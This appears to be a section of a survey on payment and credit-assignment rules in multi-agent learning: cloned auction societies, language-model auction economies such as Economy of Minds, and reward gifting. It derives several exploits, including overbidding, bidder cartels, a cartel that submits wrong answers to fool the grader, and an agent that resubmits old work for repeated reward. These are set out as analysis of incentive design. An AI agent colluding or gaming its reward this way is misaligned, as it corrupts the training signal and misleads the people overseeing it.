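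Chang's team want each agent to bid its optimal value, which is the total future reward to expect if it acts now and the best available agents act afterwards. If every agent does this, the highest bidder is always the right one to act. The team prove that these bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own bid while the others keep theirs.

For a task with a fixed number of steps, the proof works backward from the last turn. No auction follows that turn, so its value is the reward, and the second-price argument applies directly. Once the last bids are honest, the value of the turn before is also settled, so the same argument applies to it, and likewise to each earlier turn. Honest bidding is the only equilibrium that survives the repeated removal of bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. For tasks without a fixed end, the proof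 shows only that honest bidding is one equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that each agent knows the value of its turn and cares only about its profit on that turn. It doesn't show that agents that have to learn their values will reach the honest equilibrium.

The society is "cloned" because it contains at least two agents for every action. At the honest equilibrium, an agent and its duplicate bid the same amount, so the second-highest bid equals the highest and the next winner pays what the previous winner receives.

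Duplicates are also meant to prevent bad equilibria. Suppose there are only two agents. The weaker one, whose turn is worth 1, bids 100, and the better one, whose turn is worth 2, bids 0. The weaker agent wins and pays nothing. The better agent would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither gains by changing its bid, and the weaker agent keeps winning.

A duplicate solves this problem if it bids like the original. When the weaker agent and its duplicate both bid 100, the winner pays 100 for a turn worth 1. But if the duplicate sets its bid independently, it can bid 0 like everyone else, and the bad equilibrium remains. This follows from the payment rule, though Chang's team don't discuss it. In their main experiments, an agent and its duplicate shared network weights. They also tried separate weights and found little difference in overall performance.

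### Three payment rules in practice

Each network produces a range of likely bids, and the system draws one at random. Even duplicates with shared weights therefore rarely bid exactly the same amount, and the designer has to decide what to do with the difference. Chang's team compared three rules, shown here for a next auction in which the top two bids are 0.7 and 0.6 (before discounting):

| Payment rule | Next winner pays | Previous winner receives | Money created |
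|---|---|---|---|
| First-price (bucket brigade) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Vickrey | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The first test was a task with only one turn, so no previous winner was waiting for payment. Four actions paid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the system left out a random subset of agents each round so that all had a chance to win. The second-price society with duplicates bid closer to these true values and chose better actions than a first-price auction, a second-price auction without duplicates, or a version in which the winner paid nothing.

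The differences between the rules mattered more in Chain, a row of six positions. The society started at the left end and earned 0.8 if it reached the right end within 20 moves. Without duplicates, it failed to find the best route under any of the three rules. Under the first-price rule, bids fell almost to zero because each agent learned to pay as little as possible. Bids also fell almost to zero under the credit-conserving rule, because each agent received only the second-highest bid for its work and the value shrank at every step back from the goal.

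Under the Vickrey rule, bids stayed near their optimal values, but the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right, which Chang's team call a market bubble. Adding duplicate agents let the two conserving rules pass the final reward back along the chain, and the credit-conserving rule learned fastest. The Vickrey rule's bubble persisted even with duplicates.

The bids in the table can explain why. Suppose the top two bids are 0.7 and 0.6 at every position, and the society moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Under the Vickrey rule, each winner pays 0.6 and receives 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, a profit of 0.093. The same winner would lose 0.007 under the first-price rule and 0.006 under the credit-conserving rule. These bids are invented, but agents in the experiment did keep the game going instead of finishing it, as the example predicts.

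Chain is a tiny task, and each curve summarises only five runs. Later tests used the credit-conserving rule with duplicates on harder problems. In one, the society learned to rotate and shift distorted images of digits until a fixed classifier could recognise them, and scored 0.933 out of 1 on average. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a minimal example a cloned society adapted to a changed last step 13.9 times more efficiently than a standard learning method. These results show that the scheme can train useful systems, but they don't compare the payment rules.

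### An overbid that costs nothing

The Vickrey rule creates money even when every agent bids honestly. If two agents draw their values uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher value averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3, so the previous agent receives, on average, twice what the next one pays. With n agents the average gap is 1/(n + 1), so adding agents shrinks it but doesn't remove it.

A bidder can make the gap as large as it likes by overbidding. Suppose A has just acted and B wants the next turn, which is worth 30 to B. The best rival bid is 10. Under the formula, ignoring the discount, A receives the highest next bid, and B, if it wins, pays the highest bid by anyone else. If B bids 1,000, it wins and pays 10 while A receives 1,000, and the remaining 990 is money creation.

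*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a winner can bid far above the runner-up "without penalty" and so distort the values of earlier turns. The numbers and the partnership between A and B are derived from the formula, and Chang's team did not observe them. The team capped bids at 1 in its experiments, which also limited money creation to 1 per turn. That is still more than the 0.8 the society could earn by reaching the end of Chain.

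B's profit is 30 − 10 = 20 whether it bids 30 or 1,000, so the overbid alone neither earns nor costs it anything. Even a small stake in A's income would therefore make the overbid worthwhile, and A could give B that stake by paying it a share of the 1,000 afterwards.

Shared weights could also create an incentive for B to bid higher. If A and B use the same network, and it is scored on their combined income during training, an update that raises B's bid will look like an improvement. Chang's team avoid this by scoring each bid only on the profit from its own turn.

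An agent can act as its own partner, because the highest next bid in the formula can come from the agent that has just acted. If A wins both turns, the second with a bid of 1,000, it receives 1,000 as the seller and pays 10 as the buyer. So an agent that maximised its income over two turns would overbid without any help. Honest bidding is an equilibrium only if agents consider just the current turn.

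This loophole is more serious than the inflated payment in the earlier ledger. In that case C could not keep helping B for long, because it had to pay 200 for something worth 100, whereas here B pays only 10. Capping bids at the bidder's wealth would require B to hold 1,000, but B would still have 990 after paying and could soon repeat the trick.

Duplicates close the gap only if they bid alike:

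| B bids 1,000 for a turn worth 30 | A receives | B pays | B's profit | Money created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey, best rival bids 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 990 |
| Vickrey, B's duplicate bids 30 | 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 970 |
| Vickrey, B's duplicate also bids 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −970 | 0 |
| First-price, best rival bids 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −970 | 0 |
| Credit-conserving, best rival bids 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

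A duplicate that bids honestly raises B's price only to 30, so nearly all the created money remains. If the duplicate copies the overbid instead, B pays the full 1,000 that A receives. The overbid is then an ordinary inflated payment from B to A, which no longer raises the pair's joint profit but can still mislead a procedure that selects on individual balances.

The conflict between honest bidding and conserved money has been known since at least 1961, when Vickrey pointed out that an agency running a truthful market for both buyers and sellers would have to pay the sellers more than it collected from the buyers. In his scheme, a government would cover the difference. In the cloned society, the difference simply appears in the training signal.

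### What the credit-conserving rule gives up

The credit-conserving rule removes the reward for a lone overbid by giving A only what B pays. But it also underpays A for honest work. If B's turn is worth 100 and the next-best agent's is worth 60, A receives 60 for producing a state worth 100.

This can change which agent wins, and Chang's team designed a task called Duality to demonstrate it. In the base position, a "stay" action earns 0.3, and a "go" action earns 0.5 and leads to a second position. From there, one agent can return to the base and earn another 0.5, while the only other agent would lead the society into endless losses. Going back and forth is better than staying because it earns 0.5 a turn.

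Without duplicates, the agent that would cause the losses bids 0 in the second position. This is the second-highest bid, so the agent that brings the society there receives nothing. The "go" agent therefore values its turn at only 0.5. The "stay" agent can sell the base again next turn at the second-highest bid, which is the 0.5 from "go". Without discounting, its turn is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so it outbids "go" every time. The society then stays at the base permanently, even though every agent bids honestly. With duplicates, the second-highest bid in the second position reflects the value of returning, and in the experiment the society learned a better policy.

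The credit-conserving rule also creates a new reason to misreport, but again only for an agent that looks beyond the current turn. Suppose A is selling the next turn, B values it at 30, and the best rival bid is 10. If A joins the auction and bids 29, it loses, but it raises the price that B pays it from 10 to 29. The extra 19 comes from B, so no money is created. The seller can therefore raise the price by posing as a buyer, even though the winner still can't lower its own price by lying. This too is derived from the rule.

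### Rings of bidders

Bidders can also cooperate to lower the price without a partner upstream. Suppose B values a turn at 100, D values it at 90 and the next-highest bidder values it at 20. If everyone bids honestly, B wins and pays 90. If D agrees to stay out, B pays 20 and can share the 70 saved with D. Under the credit-conserving rule, A, the agent that prepared the state, loses that 70. Under the Vickrey rule, A still receives B's bid of 100, so the money created rises from 10 to 80.

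A second-price auction makes such an agreement easy to keep. To cheat, D would have to outbid B's 100 and pay 100 for a turn worth 90. In a first-price auction, B would have to bid low, say 21, to benefit, and D could break the agreement by bidding 22 and make 68. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, find the same difference in a general model. A cartel that cannot control its members' bids can eliminate all competition among them at a second-price auction, but not at a first-price one.

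Ausubel and Milgrom describe another weakness in auctions that sell several items at once. In their example, one bidder will pay $2 billion for a pair of radio licences but nothing for just one. Two others value a single licence at $0.5 billion each, so they should lose. If each instead bids $2 billion for one licence, both win and pay nothing. Vickrey's rule charges each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders, and neither winner causes any, because the other's $2 billion bid already equals the bid for the pair. A single bidder with two false identities could do the same.

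They also prove that this cannot happen if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces the bidder's demand for another. An auction for one turn sells a single item, so losing bidders cannot do this in the cloned society. The "wide market" that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose would be more vulnerable to it under Vickrey prices, because an agent may need several goods together.

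### Auctions among language models

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested the three payment rules in a simulated translation market. Each agent could translate between one pair of languages at a known cost, and a finished job paid $1. Because each pair had only one agent, some auctions had just one serious buyer. Under the Vickrey rule, that buyer paid nothing, and the platform had to cover the previous agent's income, $0.88 in one case. Under the other two rules, the previous agent received almost nothing and could not cover its costs, so the chain collapsed from the end backwards.

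Gemp and colleagues object to exact duplicates because a duplicate drives the winner's profit to zero, so an independent owner has no reason to join the market or to copy its own agent. The objection is strong for a market of separate firms, but a laboratory that trains all the agents can create duplicates itself. Gemp and colleagues instead added competitors with slightly different costs. With four competitors per language pair, every bidding method they tried kept the market going.

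They then chose the first-price rule for their language-model experiments because it conserves money and passes more of it back. The models stayed fixed, and each agent trained only a small network to set its bids. On a research task that required evidence from several sources, the market answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same model. But when the agents learned to shade by a different method, the market answered only 40.0% correctly. Success under a first-price rule can therefore depend heavily on how well agents learn to shade, a need that Vickrey's auction was meant to remove.

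Gemp and colleagues forced agents to bid their estimated value under both second-price rules, so no agent could learn to bid anything else, and the study doesn't test overbidding. They leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, go further and use auctions to train the models' own weights. A bid in their system is a fraction between 0 and 1. The highest bidder acts, keeps a share of the resulting value and passes the rest back:

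vₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁vₜ₊₁ and creditₜ = (1 − bₜ)vₜ.

Here rₜ is the reward on turn t, bₜ is the winning bid and vₜ is the value available to that turn's agent. The credits sum to the total reward minus b₁v₁, the share that the first agent passes back and the system discards, so the rule conserves money. An agent can hand over at most everything its turn brought in, by bidding 1, so the 1,000 in the earlier example would be impossible.

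Xu and colleagues also remove the usual reason for shading by training bids on the whole group's reward rather than the bidder's own credit. They replay a turn with a lower bid, so that the runner-up acts, and reinforce whichever bid led to more reward for the group. On new examples of a Minecraft crafting task, three agents trained this way earned an average of 41.5, compared with 20.3 for a single agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. When random numbers replaced the bids in the credit formula, but not in the auction, the average reward in training fell from about 42 to 31.

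## Economy of Minds and the survival of cartels

In Economy of Minds, which Qi and colleagues released in June 2026, the agents are copies of one frozen language model with different prompts. Each agent keeps the same bid for life, and the economy only determines which prompts survive and multiply. Gemp and colleagues, by contrast, trained their agents' bids, and Xu and colleagues trained the language models themselves. Qi and colleagues prove in their appendix that some cartels must go bankrupt, and acknowledge that others may not.

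### How the society runs

An agent consists of a wake-up condition, instructions for acting, a bid and a balance. A task proceeds in turns:

1. The model reads the work so far and decides, separately for each agent, whether that agent's wake-up condition is met.
2. Among the agents that wake, the one with the highest bid acts.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if it is the first.
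4. The turns continue until an agent submits an answer or the step limit is reached. The last agent to act collects the reward.

All agents periodically pay a fixed rent, so an agent that never wins slowly runs out of money. The system deletes agents whose balance falls to zero or below. A prompt generator then creates new agents, either by varying the richest agent's prompt (exploitation) or by correcting the prompt of an agent that did badly (exploration).

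The first time a newcomer wakes, it gets a fixed bid just above the highest rival's, which guarantees that it wins and gets at least one trial.

Qi and colleagues deliberately made most agents incomplete. In mathematics, a planner, an executor and a verifier could each write only short outputs. In finance, each agent had one tool, such as a search of company filings.

### Results and ablations

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
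|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% best run, 43.9% mean | 51.9%, single agent |
| Same, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% | 44.3%, single agent |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 45.0%, single agent; 50.0%, debating agents |
| Scientific research | 20.0% best, 8.5% mean | 5.0% best, 1.8% mean, self-improving agents |
| Chip design (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent |
| Cost of moving data between clouds | $657 best, $673 mean | $930, evolutionary coding agent |

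The Llama society beat the single agent only in its best run. The single-agent scores on MATH are officially reported figures for the two models, so differences in test conditions could also affect the comparison.

The finance society's score rose from 45% to 60% over 30 training tasks, or from nine to twelve correct answers on a 20-question test. The debating agents answered ten correctly. The best result on the science test, which also had 20 questions, was equivalent to four correct answers.

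Qi and colleagues then changed or removed parts of the economy:

| Version | Mean (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| Rent ten times higher | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Reward a fifth as large | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Reward four times as large | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| Finance, full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Without auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Without exploration | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| Without exploitation | 33.5 | 60.0 |

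In finance, how new agents are created affects the mean score far more than the auctions do. Removing exploration halves the mean, while removing auctions lowers it by 4.5 points, which is less than one question out of 20. The version without auctions still averages more than the single agent's 45.0%. The best runs are a poor guide, because the version without exploitation reached 60.0% in its best run but averaged only 33.5%.

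The results therefore provide stronger evidence for the benefit of selecting and rewriting prompts than for the benefit of the payments. But the payments also determine which agents count as rich or bankrupt, so a flaw in the payment rule can misdirect the selection and rewriting, which help most.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem described earlier, that competition pushes surviving bids towards the value of acting, depends on good newcomers surviving bad luck. A newcomer whose turns are worth more than its bid can still lose money on its first few wins and go bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that its chance of surviving forever is at least

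1 − e^(−λW),

where W is its balance before its first win and λ is a positive number that depends on its possible gains and losses. For example, suppose a newcomer gains 10 on 60% of its wins and loses 10 on the rest. It goes broke two times in three if it starts with 10, but only 13% of the time if it starts with 50. A larger starting balance therefore protects useful newcomers.

Two other theorems show that the society performs well if its bids are accurate. If every bid is within β of the true value of acting, the winner is at most 2β worse than the best available agent, because the winner's bid may be β too high and the best agent's bid β too low. Small errors on each turn then add up to a bounded loss over the whole task.

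Fixed bids make that accuracy hard to achieve. If an agent wakes in some situations where its turn is worth 40 and others where it is worth 80, a bid of 60 is wrong by 20 every time. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that each bid averages over the situations in which the agent wins. The theorems can apply closely only if agents learn to wake in situations of similar value.

Economy of Minds also argues that, in a workflow without loops, payments reflect what each agent's step adds to the final result. This holds only if the next agent pays what the remaining work is worth, and an inflated payment violates that condition.

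### Why a lone overbidder goes bankrupt

Qi and colleagues call an agent malicious if, in every recurring situation where it wakes, its bid exceeds the average value of its turn by at least some fixed amount. They prove that such an agent goes bankrupt in finite time, because its losses exhaust its balance if it keeps winning and rent exhausts it if it stops. An agent with a balance of 200 that loses 10 on an average win would last about 20 wins.

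The definition concerns price, so it doesn't cover every harmful agent. An agent that loses 10 in one situation and gains 15 in another makes 2.5 on average if the two are equally common, so it can survive. An agent that damages the work also survives if the next agent pays well for the result.

An agent's family of prompts can continue after the agent goes bankrupt, because the system may create a corrected version of it with a new balance. If the correction leaves the overbidding intact, the new agent can repeat the losses. The theorem applies only to the deleted agent.

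### The accounts of a coalition

To analyse collusion, Qi and colleagues add up the balances of all the members of a coalition. Call the coalition S and the change in its total wealth ΔW. Their identity, in simpler notation, is

ΔW = R + I − O − H.

- R is the external reward that members collect.
- I is the money coming in from outsiders, each of whom pays a member that acted just before it.
- O is the money going out to outsiders, which a member pays when it acts just after one of them.
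- H is what members pay the house when they win the first turn of a task.

Payments between cartel members cancel out, so B and C in the earlier ledger made the same joint profit whether C paid B 80 or 200.

If the coalition includes the whole population, I and O also disappear, leaving R − H. No outside agent can then make the coalition lose money, so only the grader, the house and the rent limit its wealth.

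Qi and colleagues prove that if every surviving part of a coalition loses money to the outside on average, all its members go bankrupt. In their proof, steady losses push the coalition's total balance below zero unless a member goes bankrupt first, in which case the same argument applies to the remaining members.

Qi and colleagues say that a cartel with outside income may persist or even become a monopoly. The proof does not establish that it will survive, because individual members can still go broke.

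The identity also leaves out rent and the starting balances of new agents. Suppose a coalition loses 5 per task to the outside but gains one new member every ten tasks, with a starting balance of 100. The births add 10 per task on average, so the coalition's total wealth grows by 5 per task before rent. The original members may still go bankrupt, as the theorem predicts, while their descendants survive. This follows from the rules, but Qi and colleagues do not report it.

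### An overpaying partner

This example is also a derivation, with invented numbers. A wins the first turn and pays the house 20. B wins the next turn, pays A 90 and collects a reward of 30.

| | A | B | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the house | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Payment from B to A | +90 | −90 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Change in wealth | +70 | −60 | +10 |

The pair gains 10 per task, so the bankruptcy theorem doesn't rule it out. But B loses 60 each time. If B starts with 200, it has 20 left after three tasks and can't afford a fourth. By then A has gained 210, which may make it the richest agent and therefore the one the system copies.

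If agents could change their bids, A and B could last longer by swapping roles, each gaining 70 in one task and losing 60 in the next. Fixed bids prevent this. If B goes first, it pays its bid of 90 to the house, and A then pays B only 20. A gains 10 and B loses 70, so the pair loses 60.

A coalition's highest bidder can never profit from another member's payment, because no member pays more than it does. To profit, it needs a large enough reward or a payment from an outsider who bids more. Fixed bids therefore make it hard for a cartel to keep an overpaying member solvent, although Qi and colleagues do not give this as a reason for using them.

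An outsider can also take A's place. If it bids 21 for the first turn, it pays the house 21 and collects 90 from B. The coalition's income is then 30 − 90 = −60. To avoid this, B would have to wake only after A had acted, for example by recognising A's style or a mark A had left in the work.

### How the newcomer rule feeds the cartel

B's high bid can harm a better agent even when B doesn't win. Suppose a newcomer, N, would earn 60 on B's turn, twice what B earns. B is awake when N first wakes, so the system gives N a bid of 91. N pays A 91, earns 60 and loses 31. If B had bid 30, N would have entered at 31 and gained 29.

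If N starts with 100, its balance falls to 69, then 38, then 7. Over these three tasks it pays A 273, of which 180 comes from N's rewards and 93 from its starting balance. After paying the house, A gains 213. B loses only rent, because N keeps winning its turn. B's eventual bankruptcy wouldn't help N, since N's bid is fixed.

The same thing can happen by accident if B is overpriced but has no connection with A. In the long run, rent should remove B, and later newcomers can enter at lower prices. But if B has 200 and pays rent of 2 per task, it can last 100 tasks without winning. Qi and colleagues trained on 100 problems in mathematics, 40 in science and 30 in finance, so this trap could last an entire training run.

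N's starting balance is new money, because the published algorithm doesn't charge a parent or any other agent for a new agent's starting wealth. In the Hayek machine the creator paid, and cooperation broke down when newcomers' money came from outside. Economy of Minds also removes money through rent, payments to the house and the deletion of bankrupt agents, so the total need not grow, but these removals don't prevent the transfer from N to A.

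If A were N's parent and had to fund its starting balance, A would spend 100 to recover 93. A could still collect N's rewards through the arrangement, but would no longer gain from the starting money itself. A would still gain from newcomers whose starting balances came from other parents.

### What a bankruptcy undoes

Economy of Minds has an unusual safeguard against payments that agents can't afford. The system saves every agent's state before a task. If an agent ends the task with a balance of zero or less, the system deletes it, restores the survivors to their saved states and reruns the task. This repeats until no agent goes bankrupt or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

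In the example, N has 7 left before its fourth task. Paying A another 91 and receiving another reward of 60 would bring N to −24, so the system deletes N along with its remaining 7 and takes back the 91 that A has just received. A keeps the 273 from the first three tasks.

The safeguard therefore cancels the last payment but not the ones that used up most of N's money. When rent bankrupts an agent, the algorithm doesn't rerun the task. If N owed rent of 10 after the third task, its balance would drop from 7 to −3, and A would keep every payment.

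A smaller starting balance would limit what A can take. If N started with 20, its first win would leave it at −11, and the rollback would cancel the payment to A. But N would be gone after one trial, despite being twice as good as B. A larger starting balance protects good newcomers from bad luck, but it also gives overpriced incumbents more to take.

### What the agents could choose

The language models did not choose their own bids in the main experiments. In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, John (2026) writes that agents judge their suitability and "place bids accordingly". But in the paper, that judgment determines whether an agent wakes and does not change its bid. One reason not to let the models set their own bids, given by Gemp and colleagues, is that language models judge their own costs and chances of success poorly.

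Qi and colleagues analyse cartels only in theory and report no experiment on malicious or colluding agents, so the absence of reported cartels is weak evidence that the rules prevent them.

Economy of Minds also tests a route to monopoly other than collusion, by adding a finance agent with access to all the tools. The number of copies of this generalist rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to one, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The result suggests that wider access to tools isn't enough to take over the market. The generalist had no partner to subsidise it, so the test provides little evidence about collusion.

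Even with fixed bids, agents can influence payments by affecting which other agents wake up. Suppose an executor has finished a calculation, and the agent that writes the final answer would normally act next and pay the executor 40. If the executor's text suggests that the calculation needs checking, a verifier with a bid of 70 may wake up and win instead, paying the executor 70. If the check was unnecessary, the verifier receives only 40 from the agent that acts next and loses 30.

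Qi and colleagues did not observe this exploit, but found that wake-up decisions changed as prompts evolved. In one science run, early successes often involved repeated checks by verifiers. Later, the executor's prompt included many of those checks, and one task went from planner to executor to final answer with a perfect score. The verifiers were still alive but declined to wake. Selection could likewise favour verifiers that ignore needless requests, since verifiers lose money by responding to them.

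### A cartel that deceives the grader

A cartel that fools the grader doesn't have the overpaying pair's financial problems. Suppose A pays the house 20, B pays A 40, and B submits a wrong answer that earns 100. A gains 20 and B gains 60. Together they take in a net 100 − 20 = 80 from outside the cartel, and neither needs a subsidy. If the trick keeps working and rent is low enough, both can grow rich and produce more agents like themselves.

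The result that useful newcomers survive also applies to B, because B's turn is worth more money than it costs. The theorem about the society's overall performance doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that rewards match the task.

In the cloud task, agents can earn a reward without doing new work, even when the grader measures correctly. The agents repeatedly edit a program that plans data transfers, and each episode starts with the program left by the last one. On their project page, Qi and colleagues define the reward as the fraction saved relative to the original cost of about $1,035. A program that costs $657 therefore earns about 0.365, even if the latest episode didn't improve it.

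Under that definition, a society could submit the same $657 program in the next episode and earn 0.365 again. An agent that specialised in resubmitting old work could profit if its bid was low enough. This follows from the stated reward, but Qi and colleagues do not report that it happened. Their chip-design task prevents it by paying only for designs that beat the previous record.

### Follow-up work

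Qi and colleagues have so far tested societies of 10 to 17 agents, according to John. They plan to compare a society against a stronger model and against a single model that gets more computation per problem, all with the same computing budget. That would help show whether the society's gains justify the computation it uses.

*Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Constantine, Pan and Ganesh, applies market selection to mathematical proofs. It reports preliminary results on whether selection by profit and loss produces more profitable populations of agents. Higher profits would be good evidence of better proofs only if the market paid for valid ones and agents couldn't get rich from inflated payments or newcomers' starting money.

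Chloe Huangyuan Su, second author of *Economy of Minds*, wants future agents to help revise the rules. As John describes the idea, agents might identify rules that hinder collaboration and propose changes for later tasks. They could, for example, propose larger starting balances for newcomers, which would help good newcomers survive but also let A take more from each overpriced one.

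## Agents that can reward one another

In the auction economies, an agent pays another only when control of the task passes from one to the other. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have tried letting any agent reward any other for whatever it does. These agents usually have no savings. A payment is a number added to the recipient's reward during training, which makes the recipient more likely to repeat what it was doing when the payment arrived.

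### What the payments are for

The payments are meant to solve social dilemmas, in which the choice that is best for each agent leaves the group worse off. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, for which that agent loses 1. Ordinary learners never solve the game, because pulling the lever only lowers an agent's own reward.

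If the agent at the door pays the helper 2, it keeps 10 − 2 = 8 and the helper makes 2 − 1 = 1. Together they earn 9, the most two agents can get from the game, and both do better than if they had stayed where they were.

### Free gifts and charged gifts

The simplest way to allow such payments is to add a "give" action to each agent's options. The designer then has to decide where the money comes from. Suppose two agents can each send the other 1 at every step without being charged for it. After 1,000 steps each has earned 1,000, even if neither has worked on the task, and all 2,000 is newly created money. If the designer charges the giver, each agent receives 1,000 and loses 1,000, so neither gains from the exchange.

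*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) compares three rules. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses what the recipient gains. Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent can give away 40 per episode without reducing its own reward, but cannot keep any of it. Under the replenishable rule, the budget starts at zero and grows by 1 for every 2 units of external reward that the agent collects. The table shows calculated rather than observed returns under each rule for two agents that do no work and give to each other whenever they can.

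| Rule | Received by each agent | Charged to each agent | Return for no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge and no limit | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fixed budget of 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Replenishable budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-sum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The replenishable rule still creates extra reward once the agents have collected some. If each collects 100, each can give the other 50, and both end with 150. Lupu and Precup did not let gifts refill the recipient's budget, to avoid feedback loops. If gifts had refilled it at the same rate as collected rewards, the gifts of 50 would have allowed further gifts of 25, then 12.5, and so on, for a total of 100 in gifts to each agent. If every unit received had added a full unit to the budget, the exchange could have continued until the episode ended.

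Charging the giver removes the joint profit but not the inflated payment described earlier. If agent A gives agent B a reward of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode and gets nothing back, B ends with 1,000 and A with −1,000. A can keep paying for the whole episode because it has no balance to run out of. A procedure that copies the agents with the highest returns will copy B.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses a tighter version of the zero-sum rule. Each agent divides the external reward it has received between itself and the others, in fractions that add up to 1, so it can't give away more than it has received. The same formula also divides losses. An agent that received −10 and assigned 60% to a partner would pass on a loss of 6, so a designer who uses penalties would need a separate rule for them.

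Free gifts are a loophole only if agents learn to exchange them. Giving doesn't raise the giver's return, so an agent gains only if its partner gives something back. In Lupu and Precup's experiments, giving used up a step the agent could have spent on the task, and agents couldn't tell one another apart, which made exchange harder. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) makes exchange easier by treating giving as a separate yes-or-no decision alongside the ordinary action, so a gift no longer uses up a step. Training both agents on their combined return would also encourage free gifts, just as it would encourage overbidding under the Vickrey rule.

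### Why the gifts died out

Lupu and Precup tested their rules in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all in an area the agents have stripped. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Without gifts, the agents over-harvested from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. The population recovered when agents learned to shoot one another often enough to reduce the number of harvesters.

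Both budget rules led to the same collapse. Under the zero-sum rule, performance dipped only briefly and reached its final level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than under the other rules. Lupu and Precup think this was because the agents had learned to shoot their neighbours to avoid giving them rewards, and so were already good shots when over-harvesting began. The agents sometimes acted at random during training, and a random gift reduced the giver's reward by 1 if anyone was in range. Learning to reward restraint was a smaller reason for the faster result.

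They also found some sign of restraint. When they disabled both beams in trained agents, the agents from the zero-sum runs had become greedy more slowly than the others, although all eventually became greedy.

Deliberate giving almost disappeared under every rule. An agent does best by accepting gifts and giving none, and these agents had no way to identify such "cheaters". Large budgets didn't draw agents away from the task, although Lupu and Precup had warned that they could. Such a shift would have been hard to notice because their measure of return added gifts to apples. A population that spent its whole fixed budget on gifts could have scored up to 40 more per agent without collecting another apple.

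*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) suggests using gifts mainly during training, when they can make it less risky for a partner to try cooperating. It also notes that gifts in repeated games can create new equilibria in which one agent's behaviour depends on being paid. An agent that would have cooperated anyway might therefore learn to cooperate only when it receives a gift.

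### Learning what to pay for

Giving is hard to learn as an ordinary action. The giver pays at once, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after several training updates, often in later episodes. Yang and colleagues designed an agent called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) to deal with this delay. It has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a separate neural network called the incentive function, which looks at what the others did and decides how much to pay each of them. Training repeats four steps:

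1. The agents play an episode, and their incentive functions hand out payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more external reward and more payments.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase

   own external reward in the new episode − α × payments it made in the earlier episode,

   where α sets how heavily the payments count.

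The new episode shows whether the payments changed anyone's behaviour in a way that helped the payer.

In this scheme, a payment raises the reward of the recipient's policy but, unusually, doesn't lower the reward of the giver's policy. The payment is deducted only from the incentive function's objective. If two agents paid each other 2 at every step, both policies would therefore gain a net reward of 2 per step.

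The training objective discourages this exchange because it counts the payments an agent makes but not those it receives, so the incentive functions would learn to stop paying. This protection follows from the formula, and it would fail if the incentive function also counted income from other agents. A pair that returned each other's payments would then gain 2 − 2α per step, which is a profit whenever α is below 1.

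LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward in Escape Room, in groups of two and three. Agents that treated giving rewards as an ordinary action sometimes solved it too, but their results varied widely between runs. Yang and colleagues also used Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only while a river is clean and cleaning earns nothing by itself. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of a single controller trained to run both agents. The Escape Room results come from 20 runs and the Cleanup results from five.

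### Exploited partners and missed work

A learner that can pay others can also exploit one that can't. Yang and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the defector loses nothing. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate, as a proof for a simplified version of the algorithm predicts. But a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner defected and paid its partner to cooperate.

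When the partner cooperated and the payer defected, the partner lost 3 in the game itself, compared with 2 if both had defected. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating look worthwhile to the partner. If the payment is real money, a payment of 1.01 leaves the partner barely better off than under mutual defection, and the payer keeps nearly all the gain. If the payment is only a training signal, the partner's owner is worse off. LIO agents can't refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

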